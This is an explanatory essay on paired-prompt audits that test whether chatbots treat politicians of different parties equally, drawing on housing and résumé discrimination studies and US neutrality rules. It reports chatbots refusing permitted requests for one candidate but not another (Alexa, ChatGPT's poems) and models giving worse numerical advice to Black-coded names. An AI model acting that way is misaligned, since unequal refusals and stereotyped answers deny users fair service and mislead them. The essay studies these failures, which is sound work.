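# Paired-prompt audits of how chatbots treat political figures

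## How paired audits work on people and on chatbots

A paired audit is a test for unequal treatment. The auditor presents two cases that differ in only one respect, such as the race of a job applicant, and compares how an employer, a landlord or a piece of software treats them. The US housing department has used the method since the late 1970s to measure racial discrimination by landlords and estate agents. Researchers now apply it to chatbots, and they can use it to test whether a chatbot treats one party's politicians better than another's.

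A two-question version of such an audit set off a political controversy in September 2024. A video on the social network X showed a woman asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Donald Trump, the Republican candidate for US president. According to The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), Alexa replied, "I cannot provide content that promotes a specific political party or a specific candidate." When the woman asked the same question about Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, Alexa gave several reasons, including that Harris was the first female vice president.

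Others who tried the test got the same result. In *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*, Fox Business recorded three refusals for Trump and three sets of reasons for Harris, worded differently each time, on more than one model of speaker. On another model, the Echo Show, neither question got a sensible answer. One reply gave the date of the 2020 election and the other brought up Alaska. Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon that the two responses suggested its technology was interfering in the election on one candidate's behalf, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham: Amazon Alexa's Political Bias Is Election Interference*.

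The cause that later emerged was a gap in Amazon's manual overrides, which are fixed replies that replace whatever the software would otherwise produce. Staff had written overrides for questions about voting for Trump and for Joe Biden, but not for Harris, who entered the race only when Biden left it on 21 July. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* attributes this account to a source familiar with Amazon's briefing of congressional staff. The source said that users had made only 225 requests for reasons to vote for Harris by 2 September, against 14,000 for Trump. According to internal documents that The Washington Post obtained, the Harris answers came from a language model that Amazon had added to Alexa in late 2023 to make it more accurate. The two accounts are consistent, though the one about overrides is Amazon's own explanation, reported second-hand.

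So the gap was real, where "gap" means only the measured difference between the answers about the two members of a pair, whatever its cause. The two answers could not show the cause. A model biased toward Democrats would have produced them, as would an employee who left Harris off the list on purpose or a list that nobody had updated since July. Asking Alexa for reasons to vote for Biden would have narrowed down the possibilities. Biden had an override too, so if the account is right, Alexa would have refused to give reasons for voting for him while giving them for Harris. Party cannot explain a gap between two Democrats. Such a comparison is a same-party pair, and a serious audit of political figures needs a good number of them.

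The difference in answers also disappeared quickly. According to the same source, Amazon added the missing override within two hours of the video. When the fact-checkers at VERIFY asked several Alexa devices both questions on 6 September, the devices refused to answer either one.

### Why researchers match cases

Paired audits grew out of frustration with using regression to detect discrimination. As Neumark (2010) recounts in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, economists used survey data on workers to estimate how pay or employment depended on schooling, experience and other measures of productivity. They interpreted any remaining racial difference as discrimination. But employers also see an applicant's manner, references and the details of past jobs, and survey data include almost none of this. The remaining difference could therefore come from prejudice or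 from something missing from the data.

Neumark's formal set-up makes the point exact. Suppose an employer's treatment of an applicant, say the wage on offer, equals the productivity that the employer expects, plus a term γ that applies only to Black applicants and is negative if the employer discriminates against them. Now send the employer a Black and a white applicant with the same schooling. The difference in their treatment is

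difference = γ + (unmatched traits expected of the Black applicant − unmatched traits expected of the white applicant)

The researcher wants to estimate γ but observes only the whole sum. In a regression, the bracketed term contains everything the survey missed, and the researcher cannot remove it. In an audit, the researcher creates the applicants and can therefore try to make that term zero.

Tester pairs are the oldest form of paired audit. Two people train to present themselves alike and apply in person for the same job or home. *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross, 2002) describes the routine for rented housing. The testers resemble each other in age and appearance, claim the same income and family status, ask about the same unit, and write up their visits separately for a third person to compare. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities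 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on the housing department's fourth national study, which ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Landlords and agents rarely refused a Black, Hispanic or Asian renter an appointment that they gave to the white partner, but they mentioned 11.4 percent fewer available units to Black renters than to their white partners. An audit that recorded only whether the tester got an appointment would have missed this difference.

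In one of these tests, an agent showed a white tester two apartments, and two hours later the same office told the Hispanic partner that nothing was available. The office may have discriminated, or somebody may have rented the apartments in between. Housing researchers therefore report two numbers. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the white tester did better. The net measure subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better, on the assumption that bad luck should affect both about equally often. The two measures differed widely in the 1989 national study, according to figures Ross gives. When Black and white renters asked whether the advertised unit was available, the gross measure was 17.2 percent and the net measure was 5.5 percent, which means the Black tester did better in nearly 12 percent of the tests.

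The net measure also has a weakness, since some agents may really favor the minority tester, for instance by keeping white customers away from a unit in a minority neighborhood. Ross describes a remedy called the "sandwich test", which sends two white testers and one minority tester to the same place. Race can't explain differences in how the two white testers are treated, so the rate of those differences shows how often unequal treatment happens by chance. In an audit of politicians, a pair from the same party serves the same purpose.

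Human testers are expensive and hard to match. Researchers pair them by height, weight, dialect and dress and train them for days, but differences remain. Because a study can afford only a few pairs, one badly matched pair can strongly affect the result. The testers also usually know what the researchers are looking for. These problems led researchers to use written correspondence instead.

### The résumé experiment

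A correspondence study is a paired audit that uses written applications from invented people. The model case is a field experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers between July 2001 and May 2002.

The researchers started with real résumés from job-search sites. To keep the actual job seekers from being recognized, they removed names and contact details and moved the careers from one city to the other by replacing schools and employers. They sorted the edited résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. For the new names, they used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to pick first names that were far more common among white babies or far more common among Black babies. They then asked 30 people on the street in Chicago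 about each name to check whether it was perceived as intended. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not perceive them as distinctively Black names, although they were in the birth records.

The researchers sent four résumés in response to most ads, two strong and two weak. They randomly assigned a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, to one strong résumé and one weak one. The other two had names like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers then recorded whether the employer called or wrote back to offer an interview.

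The experimenters drew the names at random, so the same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other. Over thousands of applications, everything else on the page evened out between the groups. This brought the bracketed term in Neumark's equation close to zero, at least for what an employer could read.

Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The gap of 3.2 percentage points means that white-sounding names got about 50 percent more callbacks. By the study's estimate, a white-sounding name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A better résumé also helped white-sounding names more. Their callback rate was 8.5 percent for weaker résumés and 10.8 percent for stronger ones, while the rate for Black-sounding names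 rose only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent.

The same data look different when counted by ad. Employers treated the two groups equally in 88 percent of cases, nearly always because they called nobody. They favored the white-sounding names in 111 ads and the Black-sounding names in 46. The overall pattern shows only when the ads are combined, because someone who checked a single ad would most likely have found no discrimination and might have found it favoring the Black-sounding names.

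Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits. They measured callbacks, a crude outcome, rather than hiring or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the name. People with distinctive names may not represent everyone in their group, and newspaper ads are only one way to find a job. Neumark adds a critique by James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, who showed that such audits can mislead even when the two groups match on average.

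### Name swaps

The design is even simpler with a language model. A name swap replaces one person's name with another's in an otherwise identical prompt. The National Academies describe the ideal laboratory experiment on discrimination as one that measures reactions to the same person while changing only that person's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not get that close with any single employer, who would have noticed two copies of one résumé under two names, so they needed four different résumés and a random draw. A chatbot in a fresh conversation, with its memory feature off, has no trace of the previous request, so the auditor can send the same text twice and change only the name.

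Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, applied the résumé experiment to five current models. They wrote 12 applicant profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medical triage, and submitted each profile under 40 names that signal race and gender, for a total of 40,726 requests. When the models rated one applicant at a time on a five-point scale, names that signal a Black applicant scored 0.047 points higher than names that signal a white one. None of the 36 planned comparisons, including this one, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

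Their ranking tests are more instructive for audit designers. When the researchers put four copies of one profile into a single prompt, under names associated with four different races, the models ranked them as tied every time. The models also did this when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When the profiles did differ in quality, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a position, an effect at least comparable to any that the names produced. Auditors can avoid both problems by putting one name in each prompt and comparing the responses afterwards, outside the conversation.

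Auditors can apply the same procedure to politicians. A hypothetical audit uses 30 cross-party pairs and 15 same-party pairs of sitting US senators, with 20 templates, which are requests with a blank for the name ("Write a short speech in praise of ____"). The auditor collects 5 repeats of each prompt, each in a fresh conversation. The 45 pairs have 90 places, so the audit produces 9,000 answers (90 places × 20 templates × 5 repeats).

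### What changes when the subject is a chatbot

An auditor can test each employer only once or a few times. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer at most four résumés, and most employers called nobody, so they could measure discrimination across a labor market but not by any particular firm. An auditor can send a chatbot the same prompt as many times as the budget allows. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups, using 216 founder profiles and repeating each 25 times. With that many answers, an auditor can draw firm conclusions about one system and one pair of names.

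The auditor gives up breadth. Nine thousand answers from one chatbot are evidence only about that chatbot, much as nine thousand interviews with one employer would be evidence only about that employer. Vohra and Ravikiran say their pooled results describe the five models they tested, not models in general. A chatbot's answers can also change over time. Facchini queried a model under the same identifier a year after the first round and found that its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen to about four fifths of its former size.

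Auditors repeat each prompt because the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model builds its answer a fragment at a time, and at each step the software usually draws the next fragment at random from the more likely candidates. Auditors can reduce the randomness with the temperature setting, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, and two of the services they used added randomness that they could not control. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) likewise found small fluctuations in the models' answers whether or not the prompt had changed.

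Part of every gap a chatbot auditor finds is therefore due to chance, as it is for the housing researcher, but the chatbot auditor can measure that part much more easily. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study of ChatGPT just before the 2026 midterm elections, sent each question four times from each of 160 users' accounts, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two answers under the same setting can differ only by chance, so the researchers could test whether answers under different settings differed by more than that. They did, by 0.12 standard deviations, a small difference that a single pair of answers could not have shown.

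In the senator audit, five answers to the same prompt about one senator show how much the chatbot's answers vary when nothing has changed. Same-party pairs, such as two Republicans, show how much the answers vary between comparable senators when party cannot be the reason. Differences within these pairs will normally be larger than differences between repeats, because two senators of one party still differ in fame, record and how much people have written about them. A cross-party gap must be clearly larger than the same-party differences before party becomes a good explanation.

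Audits of people and chatbots also differ in the form of the answer. A callback either comes or does not, so nobody needs to interpret it. The Alexa gap was nearly as easy to read, because one of the two answers was a refusal. Most pairs of answers about senators will be two fluent passages that differ, if at all, in emphasis, tone, or a caveat that only one includes. The auditor must turn these differences into numbers, often with the help of a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), for instance, has a judge model read two answers, one on a left-wing topic and one on a right-wing topic, and rate the asymmetry between them from 0 to 2, along with its direction. Text can reveal much more than a callback, just as counting apartments revealed more than counting appointments, but the measurement then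 depends on the judge, human or model, which can also be biased.

The last and most fundamental difference is that Bertrand and Mullainathan made up their applicants, while audits of political figures use real people. An employer could learn about Lakisha Washington only from the résumé and whatever her name suggested, and the researchers took care to check that the names were not standing in for social class. Auditors can't limit the information about a sitting senator in this way. The question to Alexa contained nothing about Harris except her name, but in the answers Fox recorded, Alexa added her race, her years as a prosecutor and her plans on racial injustice. A chatbot's training text likewise includes a well-known senator's votes, offices, quarrels and scandals, and the name alone is enough to bring them into the answer.

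An audit of real politicians therefore cannot use the random draw that the résumé experiment relied on. An experimenter can put Emily's name on Lakisha's résumé, but no one can give a Republican senator's career to a Democrat and have the chatbot treat it as fact. The bracket in Neumark's equation is back, and it now includes every difference between the two politicians' public lives. Some of those differences may justify the gap between the chatbot's answers. If one senator has passed thirty bills and the other three, a request for a list of legislative achievements ought to produce a longer answer about the first. This is a warranted difference, one that follows from true and relevant facts about the two people, and an audit that counted it as bias would penalize the chatbot for being accurate.

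## What counts as treating two politicians differently

An auditor has to measure a gap before judging whether it is warranted. For a template t and two figures a and b, the gap is

gap(t; a, b) = E[score(t, a)] − E[score(t, b)]

where score(t, a) is the number that the auditor gives to one answer about a. E stands for expected value, the average over all the answers that the chatbot could give to the same prompt. Suppose the template is "Write a short speech in praise of ____", and an answer scores 1 if the chatbot writes the speech and 0 if it declines. If it writes the speech for the Democratic senator in five repeats out of five and for the Republican in three out of five, the estimated gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Scoring the same ten answers for length or warmth would give a different gap.

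A chatbot can treat two politicians unequally even when the gap between its answers is zero. If one senator has two criminal convictions and the other has none, a chatbot that reports a clean record for both shows no gap but favors the first senator. The auditor wants to know how far the gap departs from the warranted difference. The auditor cannot work this out from the chatbot's answers alone, because it also depends on the facts about the two senators and on a standard of equal treatment.

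### Three standards

Neumark defines discrimination as different treatment of equally productive applicants who differ in race. To adapt this definition, let r be the facts about a politician that bear on a request, p the politician's party, and T(r, p) the expected score of the answer.

The strictest standard is invariance, under which T may not change with either r or p. It suits requests where the prompt determines the answer, such as "Correct the spelling in this press release from Senator ____" or "How many years are in a full term for Senator ____?" For these requests, any gap larger than chance is a fault, and the auditor can identify it without knowing anything about the senators. Experiments that change only the name on a fixed text in the prompt rely on this standard.

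Equal service requires the chatbot to be equally willing, thorough and careful for both politicians, though what it writes may differ. Similarly, a good librarian searches equally hard for books on two senators but may find more about one. The auditor scores the work rather than the content, checking whether the chatbot did the task, covered the main points, got the facts right and added warnings nobody requested.

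The equal-rules standard is the closest to Neumark's definition. It requires that T(r, Democrat) = T(r, Republican) for every r, so answers may depend on the facts about a politician but not on the politician's party. It is also the hardest to check, because no auditor ever sees the same record under both party labels. The auditor has to state the rule and work out what answer it would produce for each senator.

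### Four hard cases

For praise poems, equal service is a better standard than invariance. The chatbot should write a poem for either politician, with similar effort. Invariance, read literally, would require the same poem for both, which would suit at most one of them. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a well-known failure from 2023. Twitter users had reported that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump, and the Brookings researchers confirmed this in mid-April. When they tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem too.

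A defender of the refusal might argue that a chatbot may decline to celebrate people who have done certain things, as long as it applies the same rule to everyone. That defense holds only if the chatbot actually follows such a rule. An auditor can test this by requesting poems about politicians from the other party who have done the same things. If the chatbot writes those poems, the rule does not explain the refusal.

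Jokes are harder to judge because some politicians supply more material than others. Suppose a chatbot teases one senator about long speeches and calls another a crook, and the second senator really has been in trouble with an ethics committee. The difference looks fair under the rule "joke about whatever made the person famous", but not under equal service, since the user wanted a joke both times and got an accusation once. Equal service seems the better standard here, because the ethics case, though real, wasn't relevant to the request, and the chatbot could have found gentle material for both senators.

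When a prompt asks for a list of a senator's criminal convictions, the correct answer depends entirely on the facts. If only one of the two senators has any, invariance wrongly counts a correct list and a correct "none" as unequal treatment, while equal rules correctly counts them as equal. The auditor can still look for unequal service, for example if the chatbot mentions a pending appeal for one senator but not for another in the same position, or includes dismissed charges for only one of them. The choice of score matters a great deal here, because the two correct answers differ greatly in length, as they should, but not in accuracy.

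Ratings of performance in office are the most difficult case, because people disagree about which rule to use. A chatbot could rate senators by how many of their bills became law, but that would tend to favor whichever party holds the majority. It could instead rate them by how well their votes match expert opinion, but then someone has to choose the experts. A rule can therefore be applied identically to everyone and still favor one side. An auditor can check whether the chatbot uses the same criteria for both senators, and whether it declines to answer or presents both sides equally often for each.

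Brookings also found an example of this in 2023. The researchers entered "Is President Biden a good president?" and, separately, "Was President Trump a good president?" Both answers opened with a profession of neutrality, but only the one about Biden went on to list "notable accomplishments". Even someone who believes Trump was a bad president can see a problem, because listing a president's accomplishments is help a chatbot can give without judging whether he was good. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of one pair of questions, and they did not match, since one was about a sitting president and the other about a former one.

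### From a different answer to a charge of bias

People who post such pairs online usually argue that the same request got different answers and that the chatbot is therefore biased. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The requests about the two politicians were the same.
2. The answers differed by more than chance.
3. The two politicians are alike in every respect that matters to the request.
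4. When the requests and the relevant facts are the same, a difference between the answers comes from party.
5. Treating politicians differently because of party is bias.

The first premise can fail even when the wording is identical, because a famous name adds information about the person to the prompt. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because the auditor can address it under the third premise by asking whether that information matters to the request.

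A skeptic can object to the second premise by saying that the difference was due to chance. Brookings found that the paid version of ChatGPT sometimes supported a statement about prosecuting shoplifters and sometimes did not. An auditor can answer this objection by repeating the prompts, but only for the period in which the auditor collects the responses. Five refusals in April would have been good evidence about the April version of ChatGPT but no evidence about how it behaved in May, so a finding of bias should include the date of the tests.

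Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The two senators need to be alike only in the facts the request draws on, although a defender of the chatbot can nearly always find some difference between them. A birthday greeting draws on very few facts about a senator, while a list of convictions depends entirely on the senator's criminal record. The difference between the answers should also be in proportion to the difference between the senators. A conviction warrants an extra line in a biography, but not a biography that mentions nothing else. An auditor should write down which facts count for each template before reading any answers, because it is easy to justify a gap afterwards, or to reject a justification for it.

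The fourth premise is that nothing besides party could explain the difference. In the Alexa case, a missing override probably explained it. Comparing politicians from the same party is the main defense against wrongly attributing such a difference to party.

A user who can get a speech about only one of two candidates is worse off whatever the reason, and the three standards concern treatment, not motive. The fifth premise therefore doesn't depend on software having a motive, as some critics hold that bias requires. A better objection is that party is sometimes a good reason to answer differently. For example, a user who asks which of two senators is more likely to vote for a tax increase should get an answer that takes party into account. The premise holds only where party has no bearing on the request.

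### Why hiring law has an easier task

US law has settled much of this for race and employment. As Neumark explains, employers may not assume that applicants of different races differ in traits that their applications leave out. An economist may want to separate the two terms in the equation for a matched pair of applicants, the penalty γ and the difference the employer expects in unmatched traits. For legal purposes, a correspondence study doesn't need to separate them, because both count as discrimination. US courts also allow organizations that run such audits to file claims using the evidence they collect.

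No such rule could work for politicians. Race is not something an applicant did and has no bearing on how well they would do the job, whereas voters are supposed to judge a senator's votes, bills and public statements. Even party, the feature whose effect the audit is meant to detect, helps voters predict how a senator is likely to vote. A chatbot that ignored all this would be useless for learning about politics. The auditor therefore has to decide for each template which differences between politicians justify different answers, a question that a legislature or a court has settled once for hiring.

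Economists call γ taste-based discrimination, which comes from dislike of a group. They call the other term statistical discrimination, in which an employer who doesn't dislike the group fills in what the application leaves out with a belief about the group's average. Suppose an employer offers a Black applicant $2 an hour less than an identical white one. The gap could come from a $2 penalty based on dislike, a belief that Black workers produce $2 an hour less, or $1 of each. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* adds that such beliefs may be false, and that researchers who overlook this can mistake an employer's error for dislike. Each of its "isodiscrimination curves" shows all the combinations of preferences and beliefs that produce the same amount of discrimination, so a single measured gap can identify which curve an employer is on but not where on it the employer is.

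The distinction between dislike and statistical discrimination applies to chatbots if "dislike" means only that the party label lowers the score directly. Statistical discrimination is most likely with obscure senators. Asked where a little-known Republican stands on a tariff bill, a chatbot with little text about that senator may present the usual Republican position as the senator's own. This guess will often be right, but it will be wrong for senators who broke with their party. Even when the guess is correct, the resulting difference in treatment is not warranted, because a warranted difference has to follow from facts about the two people, not from averages for their parties. The chatbot could avoid the problem by stating that it is inferring the position from party.

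An auditor can partly separate the two causes by adding facts to the prompt. Neumark notes that statistical discrimination is less likely to matter much when job applications contain a lot of information, because the employer has less to guess. Similarly, an auditor can add a senator's voting record to the prompt and run the template again. The gap should shrink if it came from guessing and remain if it came from the party label. Developers might fix the first kind of gap by giving the model access to a search engine, but the second probably requires changes in training.

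### Positions on issues are a different subject

Much of what the public hears about chatbot bias concerns issues rather than people. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Washington Post reporter Schaul (2026) tested the models behind several chatbots in June 2026, using more than two dozen political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. The models had to answer each question in at most 30 words. Schaul recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check consistency, the Post put each question to each model five times and had another language model sort the answers. Its labels matched Schaul's in 98 percent of cases.

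In answers limited to 30 words, OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of cases and only right-leaning arguments in one. It favored abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care. Google's Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning. Google and OpenAI told the Post that they could not reproduce the results. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products and that its chatbot, Claude, normally has more room for context. The word limit does make it difficult to present both sides, but Gemini usually did.

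This doesn't show whether the models treat Democratic and Republican politicians equally, because the Post's questions did not compare two people and so there was no gap in the sense used here. A chatbot could argue for single-payer health care every time and still write equally good speeches for senators on both sides of that debate. Another could give both sides of every issue but refuse to write jokes about one party's leaders. The two kinds of bias may be related, most plausibly when a model rates performance, since it might give higher marks to senators who voted for a policy it favors. There is less reason to expect a connection when the task is to correct a press release.

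The two methods also have different weaknesses. An issue test needs a neutral point to measure from, and balance is not always a good one. For example, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources, which a test of balance could count in its favor. A paired audit doesn't need a neutral point, because it compares politicians with each other, but unlike an issue test, it needs a way to decide which differences in treatment are warranted.

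Issue tests can also suggest that a model holds a view it does not consistently express. In 2023 Brookings asked ChatGPT whether facts supported the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy, and then whether they supported the statement that it would be bad policy. ChatGPT answered "Not support" to both. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that in a later test of seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quiz questions. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise evaluate their own models by varying the viewpoint in the prompt rather than the politician.

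### What the US neutrality rules require

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which made political neutrality a condition of selling AI to the US government. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), the order's official text, allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers factual accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" and forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

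One of the order's examples is a paired test, in which a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. The same complaint of unequal service would apply to a model that wrote praise poems for some senators but not others. The truth-seeking principle protects warranted differences, since a model that hid one senator's criminal convictions for the sake of balance would violate it. The ban on partisan judgments is harder to connect to an audit because it covers only what developers do intentionally, and a chatbot's output seldom reveals anyone's intentions. Developers can also comply by disclosing such judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

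The order applies to federal purchases, not to the chatbots that companies offer the public. It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a politician could not sue under it because a chatbot wrote a worse poem about them. Organizations that test employers, by contrast, can bring claims.

The White House budget office (OMB) followed with detailed instructions on December 11, 2025, in a memo titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must obtain from every vendor an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also request the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, and the memo gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method. The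 rules come no closer than this to requiring a paired audit. The evaluation is optional, the pairs need not involve people, and the memo sets no limit on how much the paired responses may differ. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires two years after it was issued unless OMB decides otherwise.

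In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, put the principles into a contract clause and then largely removed them. A March draft required "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft dropped that qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version took effect on October 19. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" along with the ban on partisan judgments, and that contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also tell the government within seven days of any change that materially increases bias. A formal rulemaking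 will follow, so the wording could change again, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The executive order itself remains in force, and the Pentagon has followed it more closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo in which the department's head of contracting policy called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract templates that each branch can adapt.

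GSA also kept the right to run automated tests of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of the government's choosing. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". In the senator audit, for example, a chatbot might write the speech in praise of one senator but add a paragraph about an ethics investigation that the user never mentioned. That paragraph is unsolicited, but one official could call it ideological content and another a relevant fact, and the clause gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

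## What a famous name adds to a prompt, and how fixed texts control for it

When a chatbot mentions an ethics investigation in a speech praising a senator, it does so because the prompt included that senator's name. Substituting another senator's name may change the party, but it also changes everything else the model has learned about the person. An auditor has to account for all these other differences before attributing a gap between the responses to party.

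### Information equivalence

Political scientists ran into the same problem with survey experiments, in which people read slightly different versions of a story and answer the same questions about it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, named the condition that many of these experiments depend on. Information equivalence means that changing one feature of the text does not change what the reader assumes about other features. If B(z) stands for a reader's beliefs about those other features after reading version z, the condition is

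B(version 1) = B(version 2) for every reader

Random assignment makes the two groups of readers similar before they start, but the two texts can still give them different ideas. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed published experiments that used written scenarios and found any sign that the researchers were aware of this problem in only 14 percent.

Their main example concerns the theory that democracies rarely fight each other. In July 2015 they asked 3,080 Americans to read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and say whether they would support using force against it. The text, chosen at random, either did or did not call the country a democracy. The researchers also asked placebo questions, which are about things the change in wording should not affect. These covered what respondents assumed about the country's past, including its wealth, religion and trade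 with the United States. The answers differed on all ten features tested. Respondents who read "a democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country that was already an American ally. Many people would hesitate to bomb such a country whatever its form of government, so lower support for attacking the democracy would not show that democracy was the reason.

The respondents sensibly filled in the details missing from a short description with whatever usually goes with democracy in the real world. A language model is likely to do something similar, since it learns from which words tend to occur together. For a name swap, information equivalence would require the model to associate the same things with both senators, apart from party, which is never true of two well-known people.

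When information equivalence fails, a gap could have another cause. But in the democracy experiment, people were still less willing to attack the democracy when the researchers used a better-controlled story, and the gap was slightly larger.

Whether the failure matters also depends on the question. An earlier draft, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2015), distinguished the effect of describing a country as a democracy from the effect of its being one. The extra assumptions people make are part of the description's effect, so they are a problem only for someone who wants to isolate the effect of democracy itself. The same distinction applies to chatbot audits. A campaign that wants to know whether voters get worse answers about its candidate can just swap the names, because everything a name adds to the prompt is part of what voters experience. Someone who says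 the chatbot penalizes a party needs to rule out the effects of everything else the name adds.

### Why invented names don't solve the problem

The applicants in the résumé experiment had no public record, but even an invented name can suggest class as well as race. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an earlier survey experiment in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. When they added a rating of each applicant's quality as a worker, respondents made more similar assumptions about the two women's work histories and criminal convictions, but still made different assumptions about whether the women had grown up poor and whether they would soon have another child.

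Language models make similar associations, but to very different degrees. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked several models what a set of names conveyed, and every model identified the intended race. One model associated 93 percent of the Black-coded names with lower social status, while Alibaba's Qwen did so for none of them. No model associated a white-coded name with lower status. The same name swap can therefore change both race and perceived class for one model but only race for another, so comparing the two models' gaps would be misleading. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues compared different cues for the same group over 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and even the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue.

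*What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024) shows how such assumptions get into the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers asked the model for numerical advice about a person, such as how much to offer for that person's car, how likely the person was to win an election, or what starting salary to propose. They wrote 14 requests at three levels of detail, making 42 templates, and ran each template 100 times with each of 40 names, for 168,000 answers. Black-coded first names were paired with the surname Washington and white-coded ones with Becker. The researchers left out "Denzel Washington" because the model would have treated the invented person as the actor.

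When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle or car for sale, GPT-4 recommended much lower opening offers if the seller had a Black-coded name. It also recommended lower offers to sellers with female names. Across all scenarios except sports, names associated with Black women got the worst results. The house was unusual because a racial gap appeared only after the prompt described the property. In some answers, GPT-4 said it assumed the white seller lived in a neighborhood with higher prices per square foot, so changing the seller's name also changed the house's assumed location. The researchers therefore claim to have measured the effect of names, not of race.

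Anything a model infers about a person from the name DaShawn Washington is a guess based on a stereotype, and the auditor would like the model not to make it. A sitting senator's name brings in associations that are often true and that the user may want in the answer, but they can also include the tone of newspaper coverage of that senator.

### Adding facts and asking about assumptions

One remedy is to put the relevant facts in the prompt. Dafoe and colleagues tested this on people by adding details about the country's military strength, trade and alliances. Respondents' assumptions on those subjects became more similar but seldom matched, and large differences remained on wealth, religion and race. Telling some respondents that the situation was general and not about any specific country in the news made almost no difference. Adding "use only the facts below" to an audit prompt is a similar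 instruction, so it may not work either.

Haim and colleagues also tried adding descriptive details, which narrowed the gaps between names in some scenarios and widened them in others. Giving the market value of the bicycle, car or house worked much better, making the recommended offers virtually identical for all groups. But a price guide's $15,000 valuation of a car nearly answers the question of what to offer for it. Most requests about senators have no such number, and no figure could specify how warm a speech of praise should be.

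With real senators, the added facts also have to be true. If an auditor gave both senators the same voting record, the model might correct the error, and the audit would then measure how the model handles false claims. Invented cases have a milder version of this problem, since every added detail makes the combination more likely to seem implausible.

The most effective remedy in the democracy experiment was a story in which chance decided whether a fragile democracy survived. An army officer shot the president. In one version the president died and the military took over, and in the other both the president and the democracy survived. Respondents therefore had little reason to infer anything else about the country, and their assumptions differed much less between versions on most subjects. An auditor can't tell such a story about how a sitting senator became a Republican. They could invent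 a town where a lottery assigns candidates to parties, but the chatbot's answers might then reflect the strange premise as much as the party.

Placebo questions are easier to adapt. In separate conversations, the auditor can describe two invented candidates who differ only in party and ask the model to guess each one's religion, income and home region. Different guesses show what else the model associates with each party. With real senators, the auditor can ask what each is best known for, and may find that the model mentions a scandal first for one of them.

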